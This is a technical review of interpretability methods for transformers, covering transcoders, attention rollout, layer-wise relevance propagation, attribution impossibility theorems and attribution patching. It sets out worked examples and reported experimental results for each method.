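*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training encourages these transcoders to replace multi-step computations with shortcuts. In a small model built to compute a logical function in known steps, a cross-layer transcoder matched the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, which hid the steps the model actually used.

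For example, suppose one layer computes whether exactly one of a and b is true, and whether exactly one of c and d is true. The next layer outputs "yes" if both conditions hold. Only four of the 16 possible inputs lead to "yes", so a transcoder can give each of them its own early feature and compute the answer directly from those features. Its output is correct on all 16 inputs. But if a researcher switches off one of the intermediate results in the original model, the answer changes, and the transcoder's graph has no path that would predict this.

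Such a shortcut adds little to the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, because the penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. A feature that writes equally strongly to 16 layers has a joined vector only √16 = 4 times as long as that of a feature that writes to one layer, while 16 separate features would incur the penalty 16 times. The penalty also levels off for large values, which widens the gap. Training therefore favours early features that write to many layers, whether or not the original model works that way.

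The transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained show the pattern this would produce. When the number of active features could vary by layer, the transcoder used an average of 13.8 in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues also point to the low penalty for letting early features write to later layers. But the same pattern would appear if the model computed many features early and kept them, so it doesn't prove that the transcoder skipped any steps.

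Training the transcoder to match every MLP layer's output, not just the model's final answer, should help keep its mechanisms close to the original's, as Ameisen and colleagues hoped, because it limits what the transcoder can do at each layer. But it isn't enough, as an example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, shows. The example starts with a single layer that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder can produce the same outputs as this layer by a different mechanism.

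Per-layer transcoders might also be wrong, by showing intermediate steps that the model doesn't take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models, but it calls this evidence preliminary. Nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

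The perturbation tests are also inconclusive. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, and the per-layer ones had lower normalized error one layer after a perturbation. Over several layers, though, errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest per-layer models, perhaps because their signals had to pass through more substitutes.

For a particular prompt, researchers can test the disputed step in the original model. In the Copenhagen example, they could suppress the Denmark signal in the middle layers and check whether the later Copenhagen signal weakens. If it does, the cross-layer graph omits a step the model uses.

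## Multiplying layer-by-layer attributions through the depth of a network

Some methods keep the original layers and compute how much of each layer's output came from each of its inputs. They then multiply these shares through the layers to get an attribution for the whole network. This attribution can be wrong even when the credit adds up exactly at every layer, whereas a chain of transcoders goes wrong because each transcoder makes errors.

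### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces how attention carries information from the input tokens to a position in a later layer. Let W_ℓ be the attention weights of layer ℓ, averaged over its heads, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from. Each position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, so Abnar and Zuidema mix the weights equally with the identity matrix I before multiplying the layers:

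A_ℓ = ½W_ℓ + ½I

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Every row of A_ℓ sums to 1, so every row of the product does too. The product therefore divides all of each output position's credit among the input tokens.

Rollout uses only the attention weights. If a head attends strongly to a comma but copies almost nothing from it, the comma still gets credit. Rollout also leaves out the MLP layers and the unembedding, so its scores are the same whether the researcher wants to explain "Mary" or "John".

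Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and measured the effect of blanking out each word. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights alone. On a sentiment classifier, however, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13.

A small example shows what happens with depth. Suppose there are two tokens, and their attention weights are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.2). Mixing with the identity gives a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). If every layer has this matrix, the rollout is:

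| Layers | Credit for output 1 | Credit for output 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.090 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

Each multiplication replaces the rows with weighted averages of the previous rows, which makes the rows more alike. After five layers, both rows are close to (0.57, 0.43), so the attribution is nearly the same for both outputs.

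Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. The coefficient fell from 0.17 in models with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed.

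Most of this decay seems to come from the multiplication. If every position attended equally to all others, mixing with the identity matrix would halve the coefficient at each layer, to 0.125 after 3 layers and about 0.000001 after 20. The measured values are close to these. Biccari and colleagues likewise caution that nearly identical rows are not evidence that a model has learned anything.

Training did affect which variables received the most credit, but it is unclear whether these were the ones that mattered for the prediction. Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with an approximation to SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. On average, the two methods shared at least half of their top six variables, but their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a description of the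 attention weights, not an explanation of the model's predictions.

### Drift towards the first token

Abnar and Zuidema tested models where every position can attend to every other, and warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Most language models use this causal attention, so the first position can attend only to itself. In the example, the first row becomes (1, 0). If the second row stays (0.4, 0.6), the second token keeps 60% of its remaining credit at each layer. After five layers, the second token has 8% of the credit and the first has 92%.

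*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, under causal attention, the context of every token converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added, whatever the text means. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simplified transformer with no residual connections, in which each position attends equally to everything it can read. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, the density of its influence after H layers is

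(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, influence is spread evenly across the prompt, so the first 1% of the prompt has 1% of the influence, but with five layers it has 51%.

Real transformers have residual connections, and the amount that attention adds to the stream varies between layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows that whether the collapse occurs depends on the total amount of mixing by attention across layers. Suppose the second token in the example passes 40% of its credit to the first token in layer 1, 20% in layer 2 and 10% in layer 3, with the share halving at each layer after that. The second token then keeps about 39% of its credit, however many layers follow.

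The paper adapts the residual share to each layer instead of fixing it at one half. Across 30 model-dataset combinations, this reduced the average gap between rollout's position profile and the measured influence of input tokens by about 85%. The fixed share therefore seems to cause much of the error in ordinary rollout. But this comparison tests how influence varies with position, not whether the method identifies the words that mattered in a particular prompt.

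### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Researchers call the credit that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back from the output "relevance". They originally designed the method to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. For a unit j that adds up inputs x_i multiplied by weights w_ij, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) × R_j

The fractions for each unit j sum to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer:

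Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads.

Many rules conserve total relevance. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives 8 from one input and −2 from another. One alternative to the basic rule passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions, so the first input gets all 6. Another, the αβ rule, divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β. The first input gets 6α and the second gets −6β, so the rule conserves the total if α − β = 1.

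| Rule | Relevance of the input contributing 8 | Relevance of the input contributing −2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Positive only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 12 | −6 | 6 |

The choice of rule has large consequences in a deep network, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed in *When Explanations Lie*. With the positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The columns of the first matrix form a cone of directions, and each further matrix can only produce positive mixtures of those columns. The mixtures stay inside the cone, which narrows until all the columns point in nearly the same direction. The product C then has rank one and can be written as cγᵀ, so for any relevance vector v at the output,

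Cv = c × (γ · v)

Since γ · v is a single number, the output being explained affects only the size and sign of the result. Heatmaps are usually normalized, which removes the size. Sixt and colleagues prove convergence for the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices, provided the sequence approaches a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Rollout matrices are also non-negative, and the two-token example converges for the same reason.

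A finite network might not get close to the limit, so Sixt and colleagues also tested image classifiers. They passed two random relevance vectors back from the last layer and compared the results. With the positive-only rule, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The αβ rule also converged at the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1, although it passes some negative relevance. Larger values of α and β slowed or prevented convergence but produced noisy heatmaps.

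The basic rule avoids this convergence because, in networks built from ReLU, max-pooling and linear layers, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input, and gradients don't converge in this way. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, also avoids it. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each contribute to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged.

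Another test, from earlier work, replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. This changes the prediction, so an explanation of the prediction should change too. With the converging rules, the heatmaps for VGG-16, an image classifier, stayed nearly the same even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. The positive-only rule also produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image.

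These image-model results are now mainly of historical interest, since LRP for language models uses different rules. The newer rules pass negative relevance, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They may still retain too little information about the output, which the randomization test can check.

### LRP rules for transformers

Attention is harder for LRP than an ordinary linear layer, because both the attention weights and the copied vectors depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP divides the relevance between the weights and the copied vectors, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax.

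*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives AttnLRP's softmax rule by multiplying each score by its gradient. If x_i are the attention scores and s_i the resulting weights, then

R(x_i) = x_i × (R(s_i) − s_i × Σ_j R(s_j))

Scores of 3 and 1 give softmax weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, AttnLRP assigns 3 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.36 to the first score and 1 × (0 − 0.12) = −0.12 to the second, for a total of 0.24. The remaining 0.76 belongs to the constant term of the linear approximation to the softmax and is not assigned to any input. AttnLRP therefore gives up exact conservation to assign some credit for where a head attends.

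### Exact totals inside one layer

Chained scores can be wrong even when no credit is lost. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, tested this for Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, a method that applies Integrated Gradients separately to the attention and MLP parts of a transformer layer. For attention, it measures how much the output of head h at position j changes as the input tokens move from a baseline to their actual values:

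a_ij,h = (1/‖Δu_j,h‖) × Σ_d Δz_i,d ∫₀¹ ∂‖u_j,h(t) − u_j,h(0)‖/∂z_i,d dt

Here Δz_i is the change in input token i, with coordinates d, u_j,h(t) is the head's output after a fraction t of the change, and Δu_j,h is the total change in that output. The same calculation for the MLP part gives m_h,j, the share of the layer's output at position j that comes from head h. (This part includes the residual connection and normalization around the MLP.) Multiplying the two and adding over heads gives the chained attribution:

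c_ij = Σ_h a_ij,h × m_h,j

The attention shares sum to 1 over the input tokens and the MLP shares sum to 1 over the heads, so the chained shares also sum to 1:

Σ_i c_ij = Σ_h m_h,j × Σ_i a_ij,h = Σ_h m_h,j = 1

To check whether these shares were right, Suzuki and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the layer as a whole and measured the distance between the two sets of shares, using 1,700 sentences and BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. Every chained attribution had the correct total, but the smallest average distance was 0.214, about what you'd get by moving 15 percentage points of credit from one token to another. With two other baselines for the whole-layer attribution, the smallest distances were 0.769 and 0.784. Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking the baselines by these figures, since changing the baseline also changes the whole-layer shares used for comparison.

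Suppose a head's output is (3, 1), where the first token supplied the 3 and the second supplied the 1, and the MLP ignores the first coordinate. With a baseline of zero, the attention step assigns credit in proportion to the squares, 9 and 1, so the tokens get 90% and 10%. The head is the MLP's only input, so it gets 100% of the credit in the MLP step. Multiplying the two steps' attributions therefore gives the tokens 90% and 10%, although the layer's output depends only on the second token. The error arises because the attention step reduces the head's output to a single length without accounting for which coordinate the MLP uses.

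Ordinary LRP avoids this mistake by keeping a separate relevance score for each coordinate. Suzuki and colleagues compared attributions only within single layers, so their results don't show whether the errors would grow or cancel across all twelve layers.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The summation property also gives little information about how a model responds to small changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

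- The method has the summation property, with the average prediction on a baseline as the reference point.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can usually do this.

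Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. For each behaviour, take the user's lowest probability of answering correctly across all models with that behaviour. The theorem states that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss would give.

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but opposite local behaviour. For example, let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so the feature's attribution is 1 in both models. However, a slight increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

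Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made such an inference, taking Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. In their own experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects of small changes about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

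The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy its two required properties, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions may still be useful when the model is simpler or the user knows more about it. It also doesn't directly apply to AttnLRP, which lacks the summation property, or to rollout, whose scores sum to 1 whatever the prediction is.

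Whether an attribution is useful also depends on the question. In the example, an attribution of 1 is useless for predicting the effect of a small change to the input, but it correctly gives the effect of replacing the input with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that, if the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether it responds to small changes in ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

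### Evidence from language models

A defender of LRP can therefore argue that we should judge a method by whether its scores are useful for a particular task. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to study why Qwen3 models fail on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led toward a correct answer, then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the prompt's tokens. They found a suitable pair for only 17 to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

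On three benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks and coding, the input attributions alone suggested a cause in most of these cases. In one, the prompt banned commas, but the smallest model was more likely to write one than not. AttnLRP gave the word "commas" clear negative relevance in a larger model but not in the smallest. Many failures on the mathematics benchmark remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the hidden layers.

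People judged whether the attributions explained each failure, so some explanations may be plausible but wrong. Stronger evidence is that masking the highest-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token. When scaling the scores, Tan and colleagues excluded special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text, because these tokens often receive very large relevance.

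Researchers also use relevance rules to estimate patching effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a relative of LRP that passes the target token's output direction back through a frozen model and uses AttnLRP's softmax rule. The method loses about 2.3% of the relevance at each layer. Even so, its scores for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correlated at 0.80 with exact activation patching on the name-completion task, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

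Jantsch and colleagues also compared input attributions by removing the highest-scoring tokens and by keeping only those tokens. Their overall score is higher when removing the tokens lowers the answer's probability more and keeping only those tokens preserves more of it.

| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
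| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Conservation is a poor guide to which method will find the important tokens. Rollout conserves its total exactly but did worse than random on factual prompts, while Layer-wise Target Propagation loses some of its total and did best on all three datasets.

Layer-wise Target Propagation divides credit between the content that a layer passes on and the attention weights and gates that control the flow, in proportions the user chooses. On factual prompts, results for input tokens were best when content received 50 to 70% of the credit, while results for heads and neurons were best when it received about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues use 50% as a compromise, so a different setting would probably work better for someone interested in only one of these tasks.

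## Estimating the effect of an intervention from a gradient

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effects of activation patching without running each patch, which makes it much faster. On a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion MLP neurons, counting each position separately, and activation patching needs one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from one forward pass on each of the two prompts being compared and one backward pass.

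### The estimate and its error

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a + δ its activation on the other prompt. Write M for the output score, such as a logit difference, as a function of this one activation, with everything after it free to respond. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching assumes that M is a straight line with the slope it has at a:

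Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The slope is exact, but it describes tiny changes, and a patch is usually a large one. Taylor's theorem gives the error:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, so the first term measures how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Φ is the remainder. If H changes along the patch at a rate of at most L, then |Φ(δ)| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6.

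Suppose M(a) = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it to the prediction gives the true effect of 8. Φ is zero because the second derivative is constant.

The estimate also depends on which prompt counts as the original. Moving a from 3 to 1 changes M by −8, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the prediction is −12. The slope at the midpoint, a = 2, gives the right answer in both directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this midpoint gradient in *Whose Effect Is It?* to analyze patches to parts of the residual stream. For a component in the middle of the network, though, finding the midpoint gradient takes a run with that component moved halfway, and a researcher could use that run to do the patch itself instead.

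The estimate is worst when the slope is zero at the starting point. If a moves from 0 to 3, M rises by 9, but attribution patching predicts no effect. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, a component with a near-zero gradient gets a small score however much its activation matters. With some output measures, every component has this problem. KL divergence, for example, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, so it is at its minimum on the original run and every gradient there is zero.

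### Good circuits from poor estimates

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided KL divergence for this reason. They applied attribution patching to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, and kept the edges with the largest scores as a circuit. They compared these circuits with ones other researchers had found by hand for three tasks. On two of the tasks, their method matched the known circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that tests edges by actually patching them.

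The estimates were poor on the third kind of test, a small attention-only model completing the documentation of Python functions. They explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that attribution patching overestimates the importance of edges by roughly a factor of two. The slope is weak evidence of a general overestimate, because noise alone also flattens such a line. The slope equals the correlation, here √0.27 = 0.52, times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the estimated and measured effects must have had almost the same spread.

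However, the gradient clearly overestimated the effect of some edges. When the researchers gradually moved one outlying edge from its original activation to the new one, the score rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. Other outliers behaved the same way.

Poor estimates can still produce a good circuit because choosing edges requires only a rough ranking of them. Edges in the known circuits tended to have scores further from zero than other edges, even when the scores were inaccurate. Running ACDC on the edges selected by attribution patching improved the documentation circuit further.

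### Components that the gradient misses

Researchers often use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then patch the components on it. Overestimating a component's effect leads to one unnecessary run, but underestimating it may keep the component off the shortlist. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for these false negatives in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

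Gradients can give a poor estimate when attention is saturated, which is one of several such cases. When a head gives almost all its weight to one position, small changes to a query or key hardly affect the weights, but a large change can. For example, if a head attends to two positions whose scores differ by 6, the higher-scoring position has a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers that position's score by 8 cuts its weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the patched attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

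The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. If one layer of a 12-layer model carries all of the indirect effect, blocking the gradient there gives an estimate of 10, and the average is about 0.9, enough to put the component back on the shortlist. The average is close to the true effect only by coincidence, since it doesn't correspond to any particular intervention.

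The evidence for cancellation is mixed. Of the three neurons whose estimates this procedure improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect. Its indirect effects may have cancelled one another. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so the procedure helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

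AtP\*, the version with both fixes, usually found the most important components with fewer runs than plain attribution patching, which itself outperformed the other shortcuts in the study, such as patching components in groups. Both methods also worked reasonably well on a pair of unrelated passages, where the patch changes far more than one fact or name.

Kramár and colleagues also devised a check for components that the shortlist misses. They patch random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference is an estimate of that component's own effect, and they use a statistical test to turn it into an upper limit on the largest effect missed. The estimate is unbiased only if the components don't interact, which is doubtful in a model with backup heads.

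### Where the curvature comes from

Recalculating the softmax accounts for a nonlinearity right next to the patched query or key. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises later, as the rest of the network responds. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function (the local curvature) with that of the model's output score with respect to the neuron's input (the network curvature). The network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting attribution patching with the local curvature produced errors of over 750%, far worse than no correction.

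This is less decisive than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and f its activation function, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″ × (f′)² + M′ × f″

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The local correction that Zhang and Wang test, ½f″δ², leaves out M′, which says how strongly the neuron affects the score. It would have the wrong scale even if all the curvature came from the activation function.

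Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function matters considerably. In Pythia-410M, patching the neurons' inputs gave a median error of 35%, while patching their outputs, after the activation function, gave only 4%. For attention heads, the paper patched the head's output, so any curvature must come from later in the network. The safe conclusion is that a correction needs the second derivative of the whole remaining computation, including the neuron's own activation function.

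### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang use this second derivative to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score divides the second-order term by the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|

In the example with a², R = 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. R is useful for deciding which estimates to check, but a high value doesn't show that an estimate is bad.

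The correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate. Differentiating the number ∇M · δ once more gives the product Hδ without computing the full Hessian H, which would be enormous. The whole procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

A single correction can make the estimate worse if the slope changes a lot along the patch. For example, if M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) and a moves from 0 to 3, the true effect is 0.95. The slope at 0 is 1, which gives an estimate of 3. The second-order term is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. The remedy is to divide the patch into K smaller steps and apply the correction at the start of each. With five steps the estimate is 0.88. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

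Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of effects across all heads. The last column uses Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope over ten points along the patch.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
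| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Five steps removed more than 80% of the error in the top two rows. On the name-completion task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, as in the exponential example, and five steps left it only slightly below its original value.

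The Pythia results are puzzling because Integrated Gradients should converge to the exact patching effect as the number of points grows, but its error on the name task was still about 18% with 35 points. Something other than curvature probably causes much of the error in the bottom two rows, such as a mismatch between the change being integrated and the patch used as the reference. If so, adding more points would not remove that part of the error.

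Correcting an attribution patching estimate can change which heads a circuit includes. Over 50 name-completion prompts, patching head L4H11 in GPT-2 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero) had an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit made from the top 20 would have left it out. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the measured effect, but this moved the head up to 12th, high enough to be included. The corrected top 20 matched the true top 20 exactly, compared with 19 of 20 before. The rank correlation over all 144 heads hardly changed, so the benefit was limited to heads near the cutoff.

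### The cost of a correction

Measuring one head's effect exactly takes one run of the model. Correcting the estimate for that head alone takes a run and two backward passes, which is more computation than measuring the effect exactly. The correction saves time only if many components share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by computing one product Hδ for all components together and giving each component its own part of the result.

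However, the shared product also includes interactions between components. Suppose M = a × b and the patches raise both a and b from 1 to 2. Patching either one alone raises M by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts. But the shared product adds 0.5 to each estimate, because M's slope with respect to each component increases when the other changes. Isolating a component's own curvature requires a separate product for each component or a randomized approximation.

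### Learning the errors from exact measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact measurements of a few components to correct the estimates for the rest. They observe that, on a given prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. If a representative sample of estimates is typically 0.02 too low, adding 0.02 to all the others should bring most of them closer to the truth.

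For each MLP layer, they measured the effects of 256 neurons exactly. Of these, 64 were spread evenly from small to large estimates, and the other 192 had the largest estimates. They then added the median error of the 64 to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The results below compare the methods on 30 groups of name-completion prompts in Gemma-2-9B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each. The reported error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

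| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Learned correction | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The learned correction was much faster and more accurate, although attribution patching already had little error on these neurons. On larger sets of prompts for three tasks, the learned correction lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time to measure exactly the effects with the largest estimates.

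The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks compared with leaving them unshifted.

Errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured some attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, calculated each head's average error, and used it to correct the estimate of that head's average effect on new prompts. On factual prompts, this removed 75 to 79% of the error in two Qwen models. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and a head's errors on those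 prompts may differ from its errors in general.

Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of each component's individual effect do not guarantee that a circuit is faithful when its components change together. For example, exact patching gives each redundant component an effect of zero, so a circuit chosen by those effects would omit them all.

### Methods that aim at a different quantity

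Integrated Gradients, relevance rules and GIM all replace the plain gradient with something else, but they don't all try to estimate the same effect.

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope along the patch by the distance moved. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals the exact change if only one component moves. In practice, researchers average the slope at a limited number of points, so the estimate depends on which points they choose. For example, if M = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the slopes at the end of each half of the move are 4 and 6, which gives an estimate of 10. The slopes at the midpoints are 3 and 5, which gives the correct change of 8. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of points, without extra computation.

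Moving one component at a time is impractical, though. With ten points, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while measuring each head's effect exactly by patching takes 1,024 ordinary runs. The common version therefore moves all the components together, which takes only ten backward passes per prompt. As Zhang and Wang point out, this measures each component's contribution to a joint change. In the example with M = a × b, it gives a and b 1.5 each, which add up to the joint change of 3, although patching either one alone has an effect of 1. The shared second-order correction also gives 1.5 each, so it also estimates contributions to the joint change.

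*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, in an attempt to match activation patching more closely. Its rules treat normalization, attention weights and the gates in activation functions as constants, and halve the credit where the model multiplies two quantities. The method needs no more passes than attribution patching.

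They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few very inaccurate estimates can greatly lower a correlation, so the 0.006 doesn't mean that attribution patching failed for every MLP layer. The 0.956 is still impressive, but correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so the scores may rank effects well without giving their size.

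No theorem guarantees this improvement. In the earlier example of a single Swish unit, the true slope predicted the effect of a change better than the frozen gate did. Freezing attention weights also leaves out why heads attend where they do, as it does in attribution graphs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used their method to find circuits of sparse features for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model. These circuits were about as faithful as those found with Integrated Gradients and took less computation to find.

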